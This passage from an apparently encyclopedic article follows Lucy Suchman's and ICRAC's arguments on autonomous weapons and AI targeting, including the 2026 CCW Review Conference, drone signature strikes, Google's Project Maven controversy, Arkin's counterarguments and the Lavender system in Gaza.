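The same day, in its *Statement on Technical Considerations in Open Informal Meeting at UNGA 1st Committee* (2025), ICRAC warned about software that lists targets faster than people can check whether they are lawful. This warning applies Suchman's point about time to systems in which a human still makes the formal decision. In his *Statement on Security in Open informal consultations at UN GA* (2025), Matthew Breay Bolton noted that recent weapons treaties oblige states to help victims and clean up contaminated land, but that hardly anyone had discussed such duties for autonomous weapons. He introduced himself as an ICRAC member but did not say he spoke for the group.

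Human Rights Watch, a co-founder of Stop Killer Robots, also calls for two prohibitions in its submission to the United Nations report, one on systems that inherently lack meaningful human control and one on systems that target people. The second would include weapons that always rely on data such as weight, heat or sound to select human targets. With that ban, states would not have to argue about how much control is enough when the target is a person.

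### The draft text and the case for existing law

The Group of Governmental Experts has been working on a draft known as the rolling text. The version that ICRAC quoted in May 2025 would have states ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and the 2026 draft uses the same phrase. The 2025 wording includes a human assessment of legal obligations and ethical considerations, particularly the effects of selecting and attacking targets. ICRAC welcomed this part. But a commander could assess the likely effects before launch and never see the people the weapon selects. A government might consider that appropriate to the context, but it would fail all of ICRAC's 2018 conditions if nobody could watch the area or stop the attack.

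The vagueness of the phrase "meaningful human control" has helped to keep the talks going. Amoroso and Tamburrini write that its "constructive ambiguity" let governments with different aims discuss the same thing. By 2018 all five permanent members of the Security Council had accepted some human involvement. Russia's delegates wrote that they did not doubt the need to keep human control over the machine, while China's wanted the general concepts worked out further. A 2012 American policy directive already required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". States disagree about what control means and whether a treaty should require it.

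The United States and Russia maintain that existing law is sufficient. Its rules apply to every weapon, so they still bind a commander who sends an autonomous weapon into a crowded street. A treaty could also outlaw weapons that would have proved lawful, or define the technology in terms that soon become obsolete. Supporters of new law reply that the general rules do not specify how much time or information a person needs before an attack, so each state can decide this for itself, in secret, through its own weapons reviews.

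Suchman's position in this dispute is unusual because she concludes that these weapons already violate international humanitarian law. If she is right, existing law is sufficient in the sense that it forbids them, and she disagrees with Washington and Moscow about what that law prohibits. A treaty would still be useful, because governments that want the weapons are unlikely to accept her reading. But her premises do not fully support her conclusion, which is a reason to argue for a treaty as new law with its own justification, not merely as a clarification of existing law.

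### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, was due to decide on the expert group's mandate. Seven countries had proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, with a draft protocol by the end, according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. On 23 October Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested a slower timetable of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, which still provided for a draft protocol. Six days later 163 countries voted for a resolution that Løvold cites as evidence of broad support for international controls.

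Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding treaty (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). *The Guardian* later put the number of states pressing for new law at more than 100, according to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the effort. Because decisions required consensus, even a large majority of the 128 parties was not enough.

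The dispute was about whether the experts would "negotiate". Delegates argued through the night until just before five in the morning on 21 November, but could not overcome Russian objections to a negotiating mandate. They settled for asking states "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument. Negotiating a protocol means working on a text that will bind the states that join it. An instrument that states "elaborate" could be a treaty or a political declaration, and in *The Guardian*'s words it "may not carry any legal obligations".

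The work will continue until 2028, and the expert group is to recommend whether the result should be legally binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report. In 2019 ICRAC objected to a "Normative Framework" whose legal status was not stated, and in 2026 states had still not settled whether the rules would be legally binding.

News coverage of the outcome varied. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, stressed that states had failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. An AFP story in The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), emphasised that the talks could still lead to an agreement, but noted that countries with the technology, including the United States and Russia, were reluctant. Both descriptions are accurate, because the states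 agreed to keep drafting and any of them can still prevent the draft from becoming law.

In 2024, ICRAC and Human Rights Watch asked for talks outside the CCW. In its submission to the United Nations, Human Rights Watch pointed to earlier disarmament treaties that like-minded states had completed in 15 months or less. ICRAC asked the Secretary-General to start a forum in the General Assembly, where all states could take part and human rights would be on the agenda. Russia could not veto a treaty made that way, but it could decline to join.

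## Accurate strikes and lawful targets: drones, Project Maven and targeting software

The Geneva talks are about weapons that attack without a person's approval, but much of Suchman's research concerns attacks that people do approve, especially American drone strikes and the software that helps to choose their targets. She argues that armies use "accuracy" to mean both whether a missile hits what its operator aimed at and whether the person it hits was a lawful target. If an analyst mistakes a taxi driver for a fighter, the missile can hit the car it was aimed at and kill a civilian, and better guidance makes that more likely.

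### Signature strikes and the category "militant"

Suchman made an early version of this argument in a June 2012 post for ICRAC on targeted killing. She contrasted two events in Washington that spring. At a conference of campaigners against drone strikes, lawyers and journalists described civilian deaths in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia. Within days, John Brennan, President Obama's counterterrorism adviser, said such deaths were "exceedingly rare".

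Whether civilian deaths were rare depended partly on who counted as a militant. Suchman cites the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's count that CIA drones killed between 2,372 and 2,997 people in Pakistan from 2004 to 2011. The American government would not release its criteria for putting people on its target lists, or its evidence against them. One of the dead was Tariq Aziz, a 16-year-old who had joined a project to document strikes with mobile phones. Within 72 hours of his training, a drone hit the car he and a younger cousin were travelling in. Suchman could not say whether the operators had targeted him or killed him by accident.

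In a signature strike, the attackers target someone whose behaviour, watched from the air, fits a profile of militancy, without knowing who that person is. The White House had just approved such strikes in Yemen when Shahzad Akbar, a Pakistani lawyer, told the conference that "before they used to arrest and question you, now they just kill you".

Signature strikes are not always unlawful, because behaviour can be enough to identify a fighter. Soldiers may shoot at a mortar crew without knowing anyone's name. Weaker signs, such as carrying a rifle or travelling with a suspect, are more doubtful. Suchman also wrote that the laws of armed conflict require a "concrete, specific and imminent threat to life". The law is usually less strict than that, since an army at war may attack enemy fighters while they sleep. Imminence matters mainly when a state claims self-defence or kills outside an armed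 conflict. Her complaint that nobody could check the categories is sound even if her legal standard is too strict.

Suchman's *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy* (2020) gave later figures for Pakistan. Of 3,341 people killed by 2015, 52 were high-profile targets, 534 were civilians and 190 were children. The remaining 2,565, more than three-quarters, were listed only as "other". This group includes alleged low-ranking fighters, so its members were not necessarily civilians. But without a fuller breakdown, outsiders could not test Brennan's claim that drones separate terrorists from civilians better than any earlier weapon.

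Software that searches for suspects has another difficulty. Suchman cites Eric Schmidt, the former chair of Google's parent company, who said in 2017 that learning algorithms need huge numbers of examples and that terrorism is very rare. Rarity also means that even an accurate profile can flag mostly the wrong people. Suppose that 100 of the 100,000 people in a district are fighters, and that a profile picks out 99 of them but also fits 1% of everyone else. It flags 99 fighters and 999 other people, so about ten in eleven of those on the list are not fighters. Analysts can shorten the list if they have other intelligence and time to use it, but making missiles more accurate does not correct the list.

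### Project Maven and the letter to Google

In April 2017 Robert Work, then the American deputy secretary of defense, announced Project Maven. Drones were recording more video than analysts could watch, and Maven's software would find and label objects in the footage. To train the software, people labelled 150,000 images by hand in 38 categories, one of which was reportedly "ISIS pickup truck". The UT Austin iSchool's *Guest Lecturer Dr. Lucy Suchman Warns of Risks of AI* (2026) reports that Suchman said in a March 2026 lecture that this designation "is not something that the object itself carries with it".

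Google worked on Maven from late 2017, and the public learned of it in March 2018. The company said that the software was for "non-offensive uses only". More than 3,100 employees signed a protest. In May, Suchman wrote an open letter in their support with Lilly Irani of the University of California, San Diego, and Peter Asaro. The letter, ICRAC's *Researchers in Support of Google Employees*, asked Google to do three things:

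- end its Maven contract
- commit not to develop military technologies, or to let armed forces use the personal data it had collected
- pledge to take no part in developing, making, trading or using autonomous weapons, and support efforts to ban them

The letter linked Maven to signature strikes and argued that better image analysis would not solve the problems with those strikes. It also predicted that as commanders came to trust the software, they would be tempted to reduce or remove human review. The Pentagon already planned to install image analysis on drones, including armed ones, and the letter called it "just a short step" from there to drones that killed without supervision.

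About 90 people had signed the letter when it came out, and 1,179 had signed by 25 June. They included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Jürgen Schmidhuber, as well as two of Suchman's colleagues from PARC: Severo Ornstein, who had started the mailing list on nuclear war, and Austin Henderson, who had filmed the copier users with her. In the Future of Life Institute's *ICRAC Open Letter Opposes Google’s Involvement With Military*, Suchman said her main worry was "further reliance on profiling and guilt by association". Guilt by association can put people under suspicion for phoning or visiting a suspect, as relatives and neighbours do.

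### What Google did next

On 1 June 2018 Google's executives told staff that they would not renew the Project Maven contract. The Intercept (2018) reported that work would continue until March 2019 and that the company had not ruled out other military contracts. A week after the announcement, Google published AI principles that excluded weapons. In October it dropped its bid for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, partly because it disliked the terms and partly because, Fortune (2018) reported, it was unsure the work would fit those principles.

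There is no good evidence that the academics' letter caused any of this. When it appeared, thousands of employees had already protested and some were resigning. In her 2020 article, Suchman calls the episode a "rebellion" by Google employees, which academic researchers joined in support. Beatrice Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, also credits the staff.

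Google has since reversed most of what it conceded. In December 2022 it won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract, according to The Next Web. In February 2025 it removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its principles, citing global competition and the belief that democracies should lead in AI. In April 2026 news emerged of a deal that lets the American military use Google's Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Under the contract, the models are "not intended for" autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but legal experts told *Fortune* that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. About a thousand people signed a new protest letter, but the company kept the deal. Laura Nolan, the ICRAC secretary, who had resigned from Google over Maven, said that layoffs and the closure of internal mailing lists had made it harder for staff to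 organise.

The company has declined some military work. In February 2026 it left a Pentagon contest for software to direct drone swarms with spoken commands. It said it lacked the resources, but Tom's Hardware cites internal records showing that the withdrawal followed an ethics review.

Maven continued without Google. The defence companies Anduril and Palantir took over work on it, and in 2022 the Pentagon moved the programme to its agency for satellite and aerial intelligence. Suchman has continued to study the demand for such systems. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024) examines the Pentagon's calls for research proposals from 2007 to 2023 and describes military funding of academic AI as a form of "enlistment".

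### The humanitarian case for autonomy

A month before the letter to Google, American diplomats had given the delegates in Geneva a paper that used Maven as an example of how AI could protect civilians. The United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018) lists five ways in which autonomous functions could reduce harm:

- Mines and shells can disarm or destroy themselves when they are no longer needed.
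- Software can search surveillance video and show commanders where there are civilians, hospitals or cultural sites.
- Better estimates of an attack's effects let planners choose a smaller weapon or a safer angle.
- Weapons that find and track their own targets miss less often, so an army can fire fewer of them with smaller warheads.
- Robots that scout ahead, and guns that intercept incoming shells, give soldiers time to think before they shoot back.

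The paper's historical example is the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam, which American aircraft attacked for seven years, in hundreds of sorties, before a handful of laser-guided bombs destroyed it. The diplomats concluded that states should encourage such innovation and not try to "stigmatize or ban" it.

Suchman's distinction is a reply to part of this case. The bridge example shows only that guided bombs hit what people aim at, since nobody doubted which object was the bridge. But software that shows a commander a hospital, or a family in the next house, can affect whom an attack kills. A stronger reply is that a ban need not cover most of the examples, because a state could prohibit weapons that select human targets and still keep self-destructing mines, damage estimates and interceptors.

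Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology whose research the US Army helped to fund, defends the weapons themselves. *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013) compares them with real soldiers, who sometimes commit atrocities out of fear, anger or revenge. He argues that a robot does not have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure, and that it can carry better sensors and combine information faster. It can also avoid "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe. Arkin's example is the crew of the American warship *Vincennes*, who shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Robots working beside soldiers could also report war crimes they saw. If such machines obeyed the law better than people do, Arkin argues, armies might even have a moral duty to use them.

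Arkin's claims are more limited than this summary may suggest. He had tested his prototype only in simulation, and he said that recognising wounded and surrendering soldiers was an unsolved problem. He supported a moratorium until the weapons met international standards. In a later exchange, *The Case For Banning Killer Robots* in Communications of the ACM, he limited their use to narrow tasks, such as clearing rooms or guarding a demilitarised zone, in wars between states and not against insurgents. These limits exclude the drone wars that Suchman studies. He would accept a ban if the machines could not reduce civilian deaths.

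### Suchman's reply, and a soldier's account

Suchman replies most directly to Robert Work, who said in 2021 that misidentified targets cause most accidental attacks, and that armies had a "moral imperative" to pursue the hypothesis that AI would identify targets better. Suchman (2025), in *The Criminal Imprecision of Algorithmic Warfare*, calls this magical thinking. If analysts treat every adult man in a district as a militant, software trained on their labels will classify them that way too.

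This argument works well for errors in the categories. It is weaker for errors caused by panic or exhaustion, where Arkin expects machines to do better than soldiers. A robot with mediocre labels could still kill fewer civilians than a terrified soldier if its makers set it to hold fire whenever a target's identity was uncertain. It is unclear whether an army would accept a weapon that often held fire.

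Ray Ramos, a former Ranger platoon leader, has described a mistake he made in August 2009, when his platoon was twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of Khost, Afghanistan. Intercepted radio messages indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong place and wounded two Rangers, and he immediately told his commander that it was his decision and his responsibility.

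In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) still opposes handing such decisions to machines. He thinks software that flagged contradictions between his sources might have helped, and that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open sea. But on a city street, a child crouching by the road may be playing, hiding or planting a bomb, and in his view only a person can judge which. His story also supports Arkin, because human judgement failed when every report fitted what the platoon expected. It best supports software that advises a person who can still refuse, though one incident cannot show whether people or machines would make fewer mistakes overall.

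To settle that, researchers would have to give the same scenes to soldiers, machines, and soldiers using software, and count how often each attacked a protected person. The correct answers would have to come from investigation on the ground, because a system tested against its makers' own labels would pass even when it repeated their errors. Suchman cites work by Azmat Khan of *The New York Times* that shows why ground investigation matters. Khan analysed more than 1,300 American military assessments of reported civilian deaths from air strikes, visited strike sites, and found death rates far above the official ones.

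Error rates would not settle the argument either, because easier targeting may lead to more attacks. If software halves the share of strikes that kill civilians but an army then carries out four times as many strikes, twice as many will kill civilians. Arkin would win the argument if the number of strikes that kill civilians fell in real wars, and Suchman would if armies kept making the same mistakes faster.

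### Targeting software that leaves the decision to people

Suchman uses Gaza to illustrate the effect of speed. Her 2025 essay relies on the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, whose sources in Israeli intelligence described two systems. Habsora proposed buildings to bomb. Lavender scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how closely they resembled known members of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and marked some 37,000 as probable militants. One source said he spent about 20 seconds on each, to confirm that the person was male. The Israeli military has denied using AI to identify people as terrorists, but it said of its early bombing that "the emphasis is on damage and not on accuracy". Suchman took this as a sign that the argument for such software had moved from precision to the rate of destruction.

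If Abraham's account is right, half of the letter's prediction came true in Gaza, where the army kept human review but reduced it until it could catch hardly any errors. American forces reportedly used a later version of Maven to help identify targets in the war with Iran in 2026. Jacobin's opinion piece *Artificial Intelligence Is Already Making War More Horrific* (2026) reports that their commander insists people make the final decision, but finds little reassurance in this. Human Rights Watch (2026) warns that people tend to defer to a machine's suggestions, and that such systems can weaken the judgement that compliance with the law depends on.

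ICRAC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General* (April 2025) addresses this kind of software, which it calls "AI-enabled targeting", and repeats several of Suchman's themes as the group's collective position. ICRAC argues that training data put people into vague categories such as "affiliates" of an armed group, and that records of the past predict badly in a war that keeps changing. It says profiling replaces the recognition of an actual threat with statistical suspicion and "guilt by association". It also objects to the mass surveillance that supplies the data. It argues that producing targets faster makes human judgement impossible or meaningless, and that the supposed need for speed is circular, because each army speeds up in response to the others.

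ICRAC asks for something less definite. It writes that insofar as AI-enabled targeting "is shown to be contrary to international law", "the mandate must ...". It does not say who would have to show this or by what test, so a state that considers its own system lawful could accept the statement without changing anything.

A ban limited to autonomous weapons would not apply to Lavender as Abraham describes it, because an officer approved each target. Suchman's 2016 test is whether a person has the possibility of a deliberative judgement, and a 20-second check of the target's sex would fail it. To apply the test, inspectors would need to know how long officers spend on each target, what evidence they see and how often they reject a target, but armies keep such records secret. ICRAC's 2024 treaty proposal would cover software like Lavender, so the group is already asking for more than a ban on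 autonomous weapons.
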